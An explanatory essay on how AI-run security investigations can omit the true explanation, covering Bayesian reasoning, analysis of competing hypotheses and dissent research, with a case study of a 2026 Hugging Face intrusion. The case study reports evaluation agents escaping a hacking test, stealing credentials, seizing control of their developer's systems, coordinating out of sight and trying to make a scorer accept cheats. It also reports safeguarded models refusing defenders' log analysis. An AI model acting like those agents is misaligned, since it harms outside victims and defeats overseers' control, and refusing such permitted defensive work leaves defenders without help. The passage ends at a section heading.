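# Widening the list of possible explanations in AI-run intrusion investigations

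## How an investigation can leave out the true explanation

An intrusion investigation is an attempt to work out, from logs and other records, whether someone has broken into a computer system and what they did there. Most investigations start from an automatic alert. Detection software raises alerts on patterns that are usually harmless, so the first decision is whether to close an alert or pass it to a human analyst. Security teams call this alert triage. Commercial products now use language models for part of this work. According to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, the company's agent searches logs, looks up suspicious addresses and files, and returns a verdict of true or false positive with a confidence level, on average within 60 seconds. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* explains that customers can base further automated steps on that verdict.

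An investigator, human or model, chooses among the explanations under consideration at a given moment, which form the candidate set. An investigation's coverage is the share of cases in which this set includes the true explanation, and it limits accuracy. If the set includes the true explanation in 80 cases out of 100, an investigator who weighs the evidence perfectly will still name the right one in at most 80. Several proposals aim to raise coverage in investigations run by language models, and the test for each is whether it brings up attacker behaviour that was not already listed.

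### One alert, from log to verdict

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, describe a simple AI investigator in enough detail to follow a single case. They took logs from an attack on a web server and invented an alert for them that read only "Suspicious behaviour". The telemetry (the records the investigation could search) covered half an hour around the alert and consisted of network events from the detection tool Suricata and plain-text login and system logs.

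A fixed query first counted the events and ranked the most frequent warnings and addresses. A language model then used those results to plan the search. It could choose up to four ready-made queries and write one of its own, and it always added a keyword search of the text logs. Software ran the plan, and a second call to the model summarised the results, which included 286 failed logins, all for one user and from one address. A third call received only the summary and returned "malicious" with confidence 0.9, naming credential abuse. It could also have answered "benign" or "uncertain", or sent the case back for one more round of queries.

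The four models in the study, all small or cheap, reached the correct verdict on the attack logs in 81 to 100 of 100 runs each. They never reached it when they had only the alert and the opening counts, so searching clearly helped. But the planning prompt had already named four behaviours to look for: credential abuse, exploitation of public-facing applications, signs of a web shell (a file that lets an intruder run commands on a server), and scanning. Password guessing is a form of credential abuse. The experiment therefore shows that a model can gather evidence for an explanation its prompt supplies, but not how the same workflow would handle an attack outside the four. Even the 286 failed logins could have an explanation that none of the four covers. They came from 127.0.0.1, the address a machine uses for itself, and a script on the server retrying an outdated password could leave much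 the same trace.

The list of candidate explanations also guides the search, because an investigator looks for evidence that one of them predicts. An empty result is therefore evidence only about what was searched for, but *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) found that models often read more into it. The study gave five investigator designs, all using GPT-4.1, the same 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belonged to an attack. One design, in which each result guides the next query, dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts when its searches returned no records and 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Across the five designs, 211 of 602 wrong dismissals came after investigations that had retrieved nothing. These figures show how easily a search in the wrong place can end a case, but not how often the right explanation was missing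 from the list, because the task was only to close or escalate each alert.

### A catalog of techniques and a procedure for weighing explanations

The obvious place to look for candidate explanations is MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attacker behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE compiles from observed intrusions. Its entries have a fixed structure. A tactic is a goal, such as gaining access to passwords; a technique, which has its own identifier, is a means to that goal; sub-techniques are narrower versions, and procedures are the specific ways in which attackers have carried a technique out. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, trace the catalog to a research exercise at MITRE and date its public release to May 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. The version of October 2026 has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks alone,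 according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Researchers lean on it heavily: Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward*, reviewed 417 papers that apply or extend it. The planning prompt of Eilertsen and colleagues likewise asked for evidence that someone could later map to ATT&CK. (Defenders also speak of "ATT&CK coverage", by which they mean how many of the techniques they can detect, a different quantity from coverage of the true explanation.)

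ATT&CK lists possible behaviours but gives no method for choosing among them. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) sets out a well-known method for intelligence analysts, the eight-step analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), in a chapter of the same name. The analyst lists the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues of different backgrounds, then lists the evidence and draws up a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. Each cell records whether an item of evidence is consistent with a hypothesis, inconsistent with it or irrelevant. The analyst drops evidence that is consistent with every hypothesis, because it can't help choose among them. The analyst then tries to disprove hypotheses instead of confirming a favourite, and provisionally prefers the one with the least evidence against it. Finally, the analyst checks how much the conclusion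 depends on a few items of evidence, reports the alternatives along with the preferred hypothesis, and names future events that would change the judgement.

Every step after the first works on the hypotheses listed in the first. Scoring can eliminate a hypothesis but cannot add one, so the least contradicted hypothesis is only the best of those listed. Heuer noted that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, a finding with its own experimental literature, and his fourth step tells the analyst to ask whether any hypothesis needs adding. He also warned against rejecting a hypothesis as disproved when it is only unproven. His example was India's 1998 nuclear tests. American intelligence had reported no indication that India would test soon, but if India was hiding its preparations, analysts should have expected to see none. Heuer was certain that an ACH exercise would have listed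 concealment among its hypotheses. But that judgment relies on hindsight, because the procedure can test concealment only if someone thinks to list it.

### What Bayes' rule does with a closed list

Probability theory makes the same dependence exact. Call the listed explanations H1 to Hn and the evidence E. Each explanation has a prior, its probability before the evidence comes in, and a likelihood, the probability of seeing E if that explanation is true. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability afterwards:

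P(Hi | E) = P(Hi) × P(E | Hi) ÷ [P(H1) × P(E | H1) + … + P(Hn) × P(E | Hn)]

The sum in the denominator makes the posteriors add up to 1, so the listed explanations share all the probability. Leaving an explanation out amounts to giving it a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise because zero times any likelihood is still zero. Evidence that counts against every listed explanation only moves probability from one to another. *Is cosmology just a plausibility argument?* (2009) states that the procedure returns the correct hypothesis only when the original set is exhaustive. The usual account of how evidence works has the same condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence supports a hypothesis by making its credible alternatives look unlikely, which presupposes that those alternatives have been listed.

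In an invented case, an alert reports that an employee's account is active from a foreign country, on a browser the account has never used. The investigator lists three explanations: she is travelling, a colleague abroad is using her account with permission, or someone has stolen her password. The logs then show that the session began without anyone entering a password. This is unlikely under all three explanations, since each would normally involve a password. The table uses made-up priors and likelihoods. Its right-hand columns add a fourth explanation, that an attacker has copied her session cookie (the token a browser keeps so that the user doesn't have to sign in again). This explanation has a prior of only 0.02, and the other priors are multiplied by 0.98 so that the total remains 1.

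| Explanation | Likelihood | Prior, three listed | Posterior, three listed | Prior, four listed | Posterior, four listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee is travelling | 0.02 | 0.6 | 79% | 0.588 | 36% |
| Colleague has permission | 0.01 | 0.3 | 20% | 0.294 | 9% |
| Stolen password | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.098 | 0.3% |
| Copied session cookie | 0.9 | not listed | none | 0.02 | 55% |

With three explanations, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.012, 0.003 and 0.0001, which add up to 0.0151. Travel's share is 0.012 divided by 0.0151, or about 79%. An investigator who saw 79% for travel and 20% for a colleague with permission would probably close the alert. Adding the fourth explanation, with the evidence unchanged, raises the total to about 0.0328, of which the cookie contributes 0.018, or 55%. The cookie explanation had a low prior, but it overtakes travel because the logs are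 45 times more likely under it than under travel.

The total of 0.0151 in the first calculation was a warning sign. The listed explanations together gave the evidence a probability of about 1.5%. Normalising divides by this total, so the posterior does not show whether the explanations fit well or badly. If the three likelihoods had been forty times higher, at 0.8, 0.4 and 0.04, the favourite would still have come out at 79%. A low total does not prove that an explanation is missing, because any sufficiently detailed record is improbable under every explanation, including the true one. The total is informative only when compared with the probability a good explanation could have given the evidence.

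A residual supplies that comparison. It is the probability reserved for "none of the listed explanations", and it is included in the calculation alongside them. Suppose the investigator reserves 2% for it and guesses that some unknown explanation would give the evidence a probability of 0.1. The evidence then raises the residual to 12%, six times its starting value. With a guess of 0.5, it rises to 40%. From this rise, the investigator can see that the list may be missing the true explanation, even before anyone has thought of cookies.

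The guess is the weak point, because nobody can calculate how well an unspecified explanation predicts anything. In this example the residual could end up anywhere between 0 and 57%, depending on the likelihood. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, accordingly describe their version of the residual, a "catch-all" hypothesis, by sets of probability assignments and not by a single number. When somebody proposes a new theory, they split the catch-all into that theory and a new catch-all, and leave the ratios among the old hypotheses as they were. (Scaling every old prior by 0.98 has the same effect: the first three stay at 6 to 3 to 1.)

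A large residual also doesn't show the investigator where to look, because "something else" doesn't predict any particular log entry. With the cookie explanation, the investigator can check whether the same session appears at two addresses and what ran on the employee's laptop beforehand. A residual can justify keeping a case open, but someone still has to think of the explanation.

Tests from other fields suggest that models have trouble even keeping a case open. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from medical multiple-choice questions and told five models that they could abstain. On average, the models still picked a wrong option about 70% of the time, and a prompt encouraging abstention only reduced this to 48%. Bi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, had models investigate accidents,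 vehicle defects and server outages. Gemini 3.8 Flash found the right cause in 84% of cases, but 91% of its answers presented claims as established when the evidence only suggested them. It also closed 17 of the 41 cases that the official investigators had left undetermined. Neither study involved intrusions, but if models behave the same way in security investigations, telling them that they may answer "none of these" will not be enough by itself.

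### Three kinds of omission

An explanation can be missing for different reasons, and what might help recover it depends on the reason. Sometimes the ATT&CK catalog has no entry for the technique. MITRE's *Get Started* advises users not to limit themselves to the matrix, because it documents only observed behaviour and attackers may do things that nobody has recorded. A model that reads every ATT&CK entry before answering will still miss such a technique.

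In other cases every technique is familiar, but the investigation leaves out who is acting, or why. The practitioner guide *Alternative Hypotheses* gives the example of a phishing lure, a link to cloud storage and a run of PowerShell, the Windows scripting tool. These could be the work of a known espionage group, ordinary criminals using similar methods, or the company's own staff running an authorised test. Matching the evidence to techniques cannot distinguish between the three. Strom and colleagues advise against naming an attacker from techniques alone, because many groups share them. They also describe ATT&CK as a model of external adversaries, so a dishonest employee using a legitimate account is easy to overlook. They note that such use rarely justifies an alert without further context.

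The copied session cookie is a different kind of omission. ATT&CK lists cookie theft, but it was missing from the candidates in that case because nobody thought of it. Checking the catalog could have fixed that. Models make this mistake when they investigate problems in neighbouring fields. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a paper on finding the causes of cloud failures, defines an error category for it, in which the model settles on one explanation, such as high memory use, and never considers the network or the disk, although alerts point to them. In simulated clinical cases, *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes 348 failures to inappropriate hypothesis generation, 291 to premature closure and 90 to inadequate investigation. These counts are only a rough guide to how often the right answer was missing from the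 list, because a language model sorted the failures and inappropriate hypothesis generation does not always mean that the right hypothesis was missing.

Developers and researchers can try three main remedies. They can run extra model instances as proposers, which add explanations, typically more serious ones, or as challengers, which attack an explanation or verdict already put forward. They can give the same evidence to several different models, in the hope that the models do not all leave out the same thing. Or they can write prompts that tell a model to look for behaviour outside ATT&CK and similar catalogs.

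No published experiment appears to measure directly how much any of these raises coverage in intrusion investigations. Researchers mostly report recall, the share of real attacks that a method catches, and related scores for alert triage. Recall can rise without any change to the candidate set. For example, an investigator that already has "stolen password" on its list will catch more attacks if it learns not to dismiss that explanation when one search finds nothing.

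## What people leave off lists, and whether assigned dissent helps

Intelligence agencies were telling people to argue the other side or think like the enemy long before anyone gave language models such instructions. Psychologists have tested some of these practices. They have also measured how poorly people notice that a list is incomplete, which is the weakness the practices need to correct.

### Cars that won't start

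The best-known measurement uses a fault tree, a diagram of the ways a system can fail, with a branch for each kind of cause. In *Fault Trees*, a reprint of a 1978 paper, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012) used one for a car that fails to start. Six branches named a kind of cause: a weak battery, the starting system, the ignition system, the fuel system, other engine problems, and mischief or vandalism. The seventh was labelled "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases of a car not starting and divided them among the branches. Some participants received a pruned tree, from which the researchers had removed three of the named branches without telling them.

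The seventh branch, "all other problems", is an everyday example of a residual. Removing a branch from the tree doesn't stop cars from failing for that reason, so its cases should move to "all other problems". Non-specialists who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" about 8 cases in 100, and gave another 39 to the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. People whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put about 47 cases under "all other problems", but they put 14 there. The other 33 went to the causes still on the tree, which looked more likely simply because the three branches were missing. People also judged a cause more important when the researchers showed it as two branches instead of one.

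Experienced mechanics did better, but Heuer, who retells the experiment for intelligence analysts, reports that they raised their estimate for "other problems" only half as much as they should have. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still failed to adjust completely.

Trust may explain some of this. People might assume that whoever drew the diagram had included the main causes, which would give them a reason to keep the last branch small. This explanation is less plausible for the mechanics, who had their own experience of how often starting systems fail. Whether or not trust is the reason, people end up too confident in the listed causes.

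The experiment measured how much probability people held back for unnamed causes, but didn't require them to name any. Heuer thinks people are bad at that harder task, based on three years of research by Charles Gettys and colleagues at the University of Oklahoma, but he leaves open whether they can't identify the full range of answers or don't take the time. Assigning someone to search for alternatives could help a lot if people don't take the time, but if they can't think of the answers, the person assigned will probably miss them too.

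### Devil's advocates and red teams

Heuer's devil's advocate defends a minority view as strenuously as possible, by choice or by assignment and perhaps without believing it, to show how different the evidence looks under other assumptions. His example is the head of an American facility abroad who fears a terrorist attack. The usual response is to review the existing security measures, but the staff responsible for those measures will want the review to find them satisfactory. Heuer would instead have one person or a small group draw up actual plans for an attack. Because their assignment is to find weaknesses, they can point out ones that embarrass their colleagues. The obstacle in this example is partly social, since someone on the staff may already know about a weakness and have kept quiet.

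Heuer also recommends an exercise he calls thinking backwards. The analyst assumes that an unexpected event has already happened, then works out what must have happened six months before it, and six months before that. Heuer says analysts are often surprised at how plausible a story they can construct. He considers the exercise especially useful for unlikely events with serious consequences, but he offers no test of it.

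CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) sorts 12 techniques into three groups, placing devil's advocacy among the contrarian techniques and red team analysis among the imaginative ones. According to mattdot's *Devil’s Advocacy*, a summary of the primer's entry on that technique, the advocate outlines the prevailing judgement with its key assumptions and evidence, then builds the best possible case for an alternative. The technique suits questions on which analysts hold a strong consensus, or on which a wrong answer would have serious consequences. In red team analysis, analysts put themselves in the adversary's place and ask how the adversary would see the situation and what it would do. A devil's advocate mainly challenges a conclusion that colleagues have already reached, whereas a red team starts from the adversary's aims and mainly proposes possibilities. The red team would therefore probably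 add more to a list of explanations.

Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, describes a failed attempt to make devil's advocacy routine in American intelligence. After the agencies failed to foresee the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, William Colby, the director of central intelligence, concluded that analysis needed an automatic challenge to consensus. His staff tried out a devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts in January 1974, and in November they completed a proposal based on interviews with senior managers. Most of the managers disliked the idea of a permanent mechanism. Some called it artificial and said the role drives its holder to increasingly extreme positions, partly because everyone knows it is a role. One asked what policymakers should do with a dissenting assessment that the agencies had no grounds to think correct.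 But even sceptics saw a use for worst-case analysis where the less likely outcome would seriously damage American interests.

The agencies never adopted the mechanism, although Marchio credits the failed attempt with helping to bring about later ones, such as the Red Cell that the director set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The managers had a stake in the matter, since the advocate would have been criticising their own organisations' papers. But an experiment can test their complaint about artificiality.

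### The same arguments, sincere or assigned

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues ran experiments of this kind. *Spirituality & Health*'s "How to Make the Best Decisions" (2018) describes one in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant read arguments that the researchers had written but presented as coming from other group members. On the first ballot, each learned that two others shared her preference for a low award. Another member, person B, either agreed as well or argued for a high award. Some participants believed that B meant it, while others were told that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate, but B's arguments were word for word the same. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted these thoughts, separating the participants' own ideas from paraphrases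 of what they had read.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that sincere dissent had worked better than role-played dissent in an earlier comparison. The devil's advocate mainly led people to bolster the view they already held, and did little to start them thinking in new directions. The 2001 study measured the number and quality of the solutions participants produced. The advocate's real opinion was either known to match the assigned position, known to contradict it, or unknown. The sincere dissenter did better than the advocate in all three conditions, even when the advocate was known to believe the assigned position, so the assignment itself seems to have weakened the effect. Varol (2018), summarising this research, says that groups with an appointed devil's advocate hardly differed in original thinking from groups with no dissenter.

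In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's explanation is that a person who truly disagrees stimulates other people's thinking, whereas nobody can really argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that a sincere challenge frees people from the majority's influence even when the challenger is wrong.

A dissenter can lengthen a list of explanations by adding to it or by prompting other people to add to it. The compensation experiment tested only the second, because B followed a script, and the assigned dissenter did poorly at prompting the listeners. The experiment could not show whether a person assigned to dissent would have thought of a new argument. The size of an award also has no known right answer, so having more or better thoughts about it does not show that people covered the possibilities. The comparisons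 also did not test red teams, since nobody in them had to plan as an adversary would.

A defender of devil's advocacy could reply that Nemeth and her colleagues measured the wrong thing. In mattdot's summary, the technique is valuable because it makes analysts review information more sceptically and exposes hidden assumptions, so any new ideas would be a bonus. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro give this reply some support in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*. They gave 25 groups a complex planning task and had each use either devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry. Dialectical inquiry opposes a plan with a full counter-plan built on contrary assumptions. The devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions but took longer over their plans. The experiment compared only these two forms of organised dissent, so it doesn't show whether either works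 better than ordinary discussion.

Devil's advocacy can help an investigation by exposing an assumption, and Nemeth's counts could miss that benefit. In the invented case of the copied session cookie, an advocate could have attacked the assumption that somebody had entered a password. But there is little evidence that advocacy reliably exposes assumptions, and people were found to respond to an advocate by strengthening their first view instead of re-examining the assumptions behind it.

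### Trials of competing hypotheses

The ACH procedure does not require anyone to pretend to disagree. It also has an explicit step for listing hypotheses, which should make it the easiest of these practices to test for coverage. Researchers have run several controlled trials, but in most of them they gave participants the hypotheses.

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a trial with fifty analysts at a British intelligence organisation. A randomly chosen half first took a half-day course in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Each analyst had to judge which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to. The scenario gave each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and how common each of 12 characteristics, such as a language, was in each tribe. Bayes' rule, with the characteristics treated as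 independent, gives a 46% probability that he belonged to the second-largest tribe and a 31% probability that he belonged to the largest. Where a total in the table is below 25, the researchers could not apply the measure to every analyst.

| What the analysts did | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
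| Considered how well each item of evidence told the tribes apart | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Scored the evidence consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

A random pick among four tribes would be right a quarter of the time, so neither group did much better than guessing. Trained analysts did pay more attention than untrained ones to which evidence could separate the tribes, but most of them ignored the population shares, which ACH has no step for. Only 5 of the 25 followed ACH's central rule and ranked the tribes solely by the evidence against them; most also added up the evidence in favour. The trial therefore tested ACH as analysts apply it after half a day's teaching, which is probably how many of them use it at work.

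The researchers also recorded whether each analyst identified all the hypotheses, and 23 of the trained and all 25 of the untrained analysts did. The scenario named the four tribes, so analysts only had to copy them out, and the counts don't show how well they would list hypotheses on their own. Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such a tidy problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy real one. That is reasonable for weighing evidence but not for listing hypotheses, because the analysts didn't have to come up with any.

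Other studies have the same limitation. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) analysed the probabilities that analysts gave in this same experiment and found those of the ACH group less coherent and marginally less accurate. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) used less reliable evidence, as real evidence often is, but its 227 participants assigned probabilities to two alternatives that the researchers had supplied. Supplying a list is sensible in a study of judgement, because everyone then answers the same question, but it means that these results don't show whether ACH helps people think of explanations.

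Dhami and colleagues also review earlier, smaller trials, which mostly concerned confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Lehner and colleagues (2008) studied 24 people and found that ACH reduced the bias only in those with no experience of analysis, who had been more biased to begin with. Convertino and colleagues (2008) had nine groups of three students use a shared version of ACH. The bias persisted in every group, but it was stronger in groups whose members held similar beliefs than in those whose members really disagreed. That fits Nemeth's results, though nine groups are too few to establish much.

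Two studies by Kretz and colleagues, from 2012 and 2013, did count the hypotheses people generated. The participants were 27 junior engineers with no experience of analysis. Those who used ACH did not consistently produce more hypotheses than those who used link analysis, which charts connections between people and events, or a method of extracting and weighting information. The sample was too small for statistical tests, and some engineers in the comparison groups already knew ACH and may have used it. A count also doesn't distinguish right hypotheses from wrong ones, so even if ACH users had clearly produced more, it would not have shown whether they listed the true explanation more often.

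## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In most trials of the competing-hypotheses method, the researchers supplied the list of possible explanations. Real investigators have to write their own. Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets, had to do so after a break-in in July 2026. The intruders turned out to be AI agents (language models that act by running software) from a test at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Hugging Face did not mention that possibility when it first described the attack. Both companies have since published detailed accounts, which make it possible to ask whether a wider list would have helped.

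### What Hugging Face saw and what it left open

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes an intrusion that began with a malicious dataset and spread through several groups of internal servers over a weekend. The intruder reached some internal datasets and collected credentials. By that date, the company had found no tampering with public models or datasets but was still checking whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data.

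Hugging Face described the attacker as "an autonomous agent framework" that had carried out many thousands of actions and seemed to be built on software for security research. The company did not know which language model the agents used, but said it could have been a hosted model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can run it. The disclosure did not suggest who was running the agents or why. On 20 July, Fortune (2026) reported that the company still did not know which model was used.

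Neither possibility was right. The models belonged to OpenAI, which had itself reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks to measure what they could do. Both possibilities also assumed that whoever ran the agents wanted to break in. Hugging Face in effect kept the whole residual on the operator's identity and accused nobody, which was better than naming the wrong culprit.

The company's detection system rated the danger too low, according to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. This is a different problem from a missing explanation. Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security telemetry, and it credits them with connecting the signals that revealed the compromise. ZenML's analysis and TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, which both draw on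 a later timeline from Hugging Face, add that the system then failed to alert the staff on call. noze's summary reports instead that the system never connected the signals, but the company's own disclosure supports the other version.

An agent told to argue for worse scenarios might have got a person to respond sooner, which could have mattered more than anything else in this case because the intruder was already inside. But that would have improved alert triage rather than widened the list of explanations, which already included a break-in.

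### The models that refused

Hugging Face had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the intruder had done. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. ZenML identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable, both from Anthropic. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers, which also kept the attacker's data, and any credentials in it, inside the company.

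GLM-5.2 helped reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. The model also helped decode data that the intruder had disguised. According to noze, a plain search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the decoding revealed. These uses improved the evidence, but Hugging Face does not describe asking any model to suggest who was behind the attack or why, so the incident did not test a proposer agent.

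Hugging Face's experience points to a practical difficulty with using a proposer. A proposer that reads raw logs would submit the same commands and code that the safeguards blocked. Giving it a plain-language summary might avoid this, but investigators would still be asking it what an intruder could have done or might do next, which resembles asking for help with an attack. The incident doesn't show how often such a request would fail, because Hugging Face was asking for log analysis.

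An outright refusal is easy to notice. Investigators would find it harder to notice if a model answered but left out the more dangerous scenarios, or if software recorded a blocked request as "no further explanations". They would then continue with a short list that looked as if somebody had tried to extend it. The models that Tsegai and colleagues tested misread empty search results in a similar way.

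Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves, and to test it, before they need it. The security training organisation SANS gives similar advice, and warns that a procedure for requesting exceptions from a provider is no substitute for having such a model. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for defenders only after the two companies had worked out what had happened.

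### Who supplied the explanation

When Hugging Face later published a fuller account, it could name the actor and an apparent motive. The dates show where it got this information. The dates for OpenAI's side come mainly from the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9–13 July | Period covered by the attacker actions that Hugging Face recovered |
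| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, with the model and operator unknown |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to unexpected behaviour by agents in a test, with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies compare evidence |
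| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes its technical timeline, including a motive |

The comparison on 20 July began when OpenAI warned Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents had obtained some of Hugging Face's credentials and that it should replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its intruder had taken them. It added that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that OpenAI's agents had used for storage. Willison, a software developer who reconstructed the sequence from a talk by OpenAI, concludes that OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible.

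The public explanation therefore came from OpenAI, and evidence from Hugging Face helped confirm it. Although Hugging Face's timeline of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), introduces the motive with the words "As far as we were able to infer", the passage can't count as an independent discovery, because OpenAI (2026) had published much the same motive six days earlier and also contributed to Hugging Face's account. Schneier (2026) quotes the passage at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Staff at Hugging Face may have suspected OpenAI before 20 July, but neither company has published anything to show it.

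The explanation of the agents' motive changed again in August. In July, both companies had concluded that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to ExploitGym, a set of test tasks in which a model must find and exploit software vulnerabilities. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' behaviour on behalf of the evaluation organisation METR. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that they concluded the agents were trying to understand how the test's scoring software worked. In a short summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents had a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym within four hours, and then spent days trying to make the scorer accept such cheats. The revised motive fits this behaviour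 better, because agents that already had a general cheat had less need of the solutions.

Hugging Face could hardly have settled that question alone. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board inside OpenAI's systems, and Hugging Face had no access to the board. Even OpenAI's investigators had to be careful, because 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. A longer list of possible explanations at Hugging Face might have included "agents trying to cheat on a test", but Hugging Face probably could not have determined from its own logs whether the agents wanted the answers or the scoring method.

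### Earlier signs

OpenAI's technical report traces related behaviour back to May. On 13 May an agent in a training run searched Hugging Face for a file it needed, using an access token (a kind of password for software) that someone had left exposed on the internet. On 26 May other agents found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on the site. The 26 May activity took place in an unrelated research project, and OpenAI has no evidence connecting it with the July intrusion. A different link is that the agents that started the July message board had been trained when earlier agents were already leaving each other messages.

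If Hugging Face had noticed the May activity and traced it to OpenAI, an escaped test would have deserved a higher starting probability in July. But the tokens belonged to ordinary users, so the activity may well have looked like the work of those users or a common thief.

OpenAI was in a better position to make the connection. On 27 June one of its monitoring tools raised an alert, and the staff who investigated traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym test. They identified the right actor but advised that the test did not need to stop. Three weeks later Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent, apparently built on security-research software, had broken into its systems. OpenAI's first recorded response was to ask whether its own data was safe. Perhaps the people who made contact on 17 July knew little about the June alert. Either way, a company can have evidence for an explanation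 without anyone there considering it.

### What was missing

The intrusion involved previously unknown software flaws, but ATT&CK can still cover the techniques used to exploit such flaws. A single entry, such as exploiting a public-facing application, can apply to many flaws that nobody has found yet. Elastic, a company that sells detection software, called the intruder's path familiar and matched each stage to existing detection rules. Elastic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Hugging Face also considered the weaknesses familiar and judged that a capable human attacker could have found them. The agents stood out for their speed and the number of things they tried. A prompt asking for techniques outside ATT&CK would probably have missed the main gap.

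That gap concerned who was acting and why. Hugging Face had recognised an autonomous agent, but its published account did not consider that the agent might have escaped from a developer's own test. This was also partly a failure to think of something already known. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in which all five leading models tried to cheat on hacking evaluations in 8 to 14% of cases. One of the most common methods was attacking a system other than the intended target. The institute published these results in about the same month as the intrusion, so Hugging Face may not have seen them, but it could have thought of this explanation without inside knowledge of OpenAI.

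Listing an escaped test as a possible explanation would have given the investigators specific things to look for. They could have checked whether the stolen material was related to AI evaluations. The only customer content the intruder opened turned out to be five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test, CyberGym. They could also have asked whose server name was in the logs. This evidence would not have been conclusive, because the server name was consistent with an intruder who had also broken into OpenAI, and the agents took private code and many credentials, as an ordinary thief might. It is also unclear how much of this evidence Hugging Face had found by 16 July.

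The right explanation would have made little difference to containment. Hugging Face cut off the intruder, closed the flaws, rebuilt servers and replaced credentials without knowing who was responsible. The explanation would have helped more at OpenAI, which began shutting down the ExploitGym tests only after the alert of 19 July. That same day, agents gained extensive control over parts of OpenAI's own systems. If Hugging Face had called on 14 or 15 July to ask whether one of OpenAI's tests had got loose, OpenAI might have stopped the tests several days earlier.

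One incident, viewed in hindsight, can't show that a proposer agent, a group of different models or a broader prompt would have led anyone to make that call. A list wide enough to include an escaped evaluation might also have included a hostile government, a criminal group, a dishonest employee and a security researcher who had gone too far, and the investigators would have had to decide which to pursue while they were still rebuilding servers. Asking a current model to explain the intrusion would prove little, because the answer may be in its training data. A fairer test, which nobody appears to have published, would give models trained before July 2026 only the evidence that Hugging Face had on 16 July, and count how often they list an escaped evaluation and how many wrong explanations they add.

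## AgentSOC and ProvAgent: agents that propose attacks and test them

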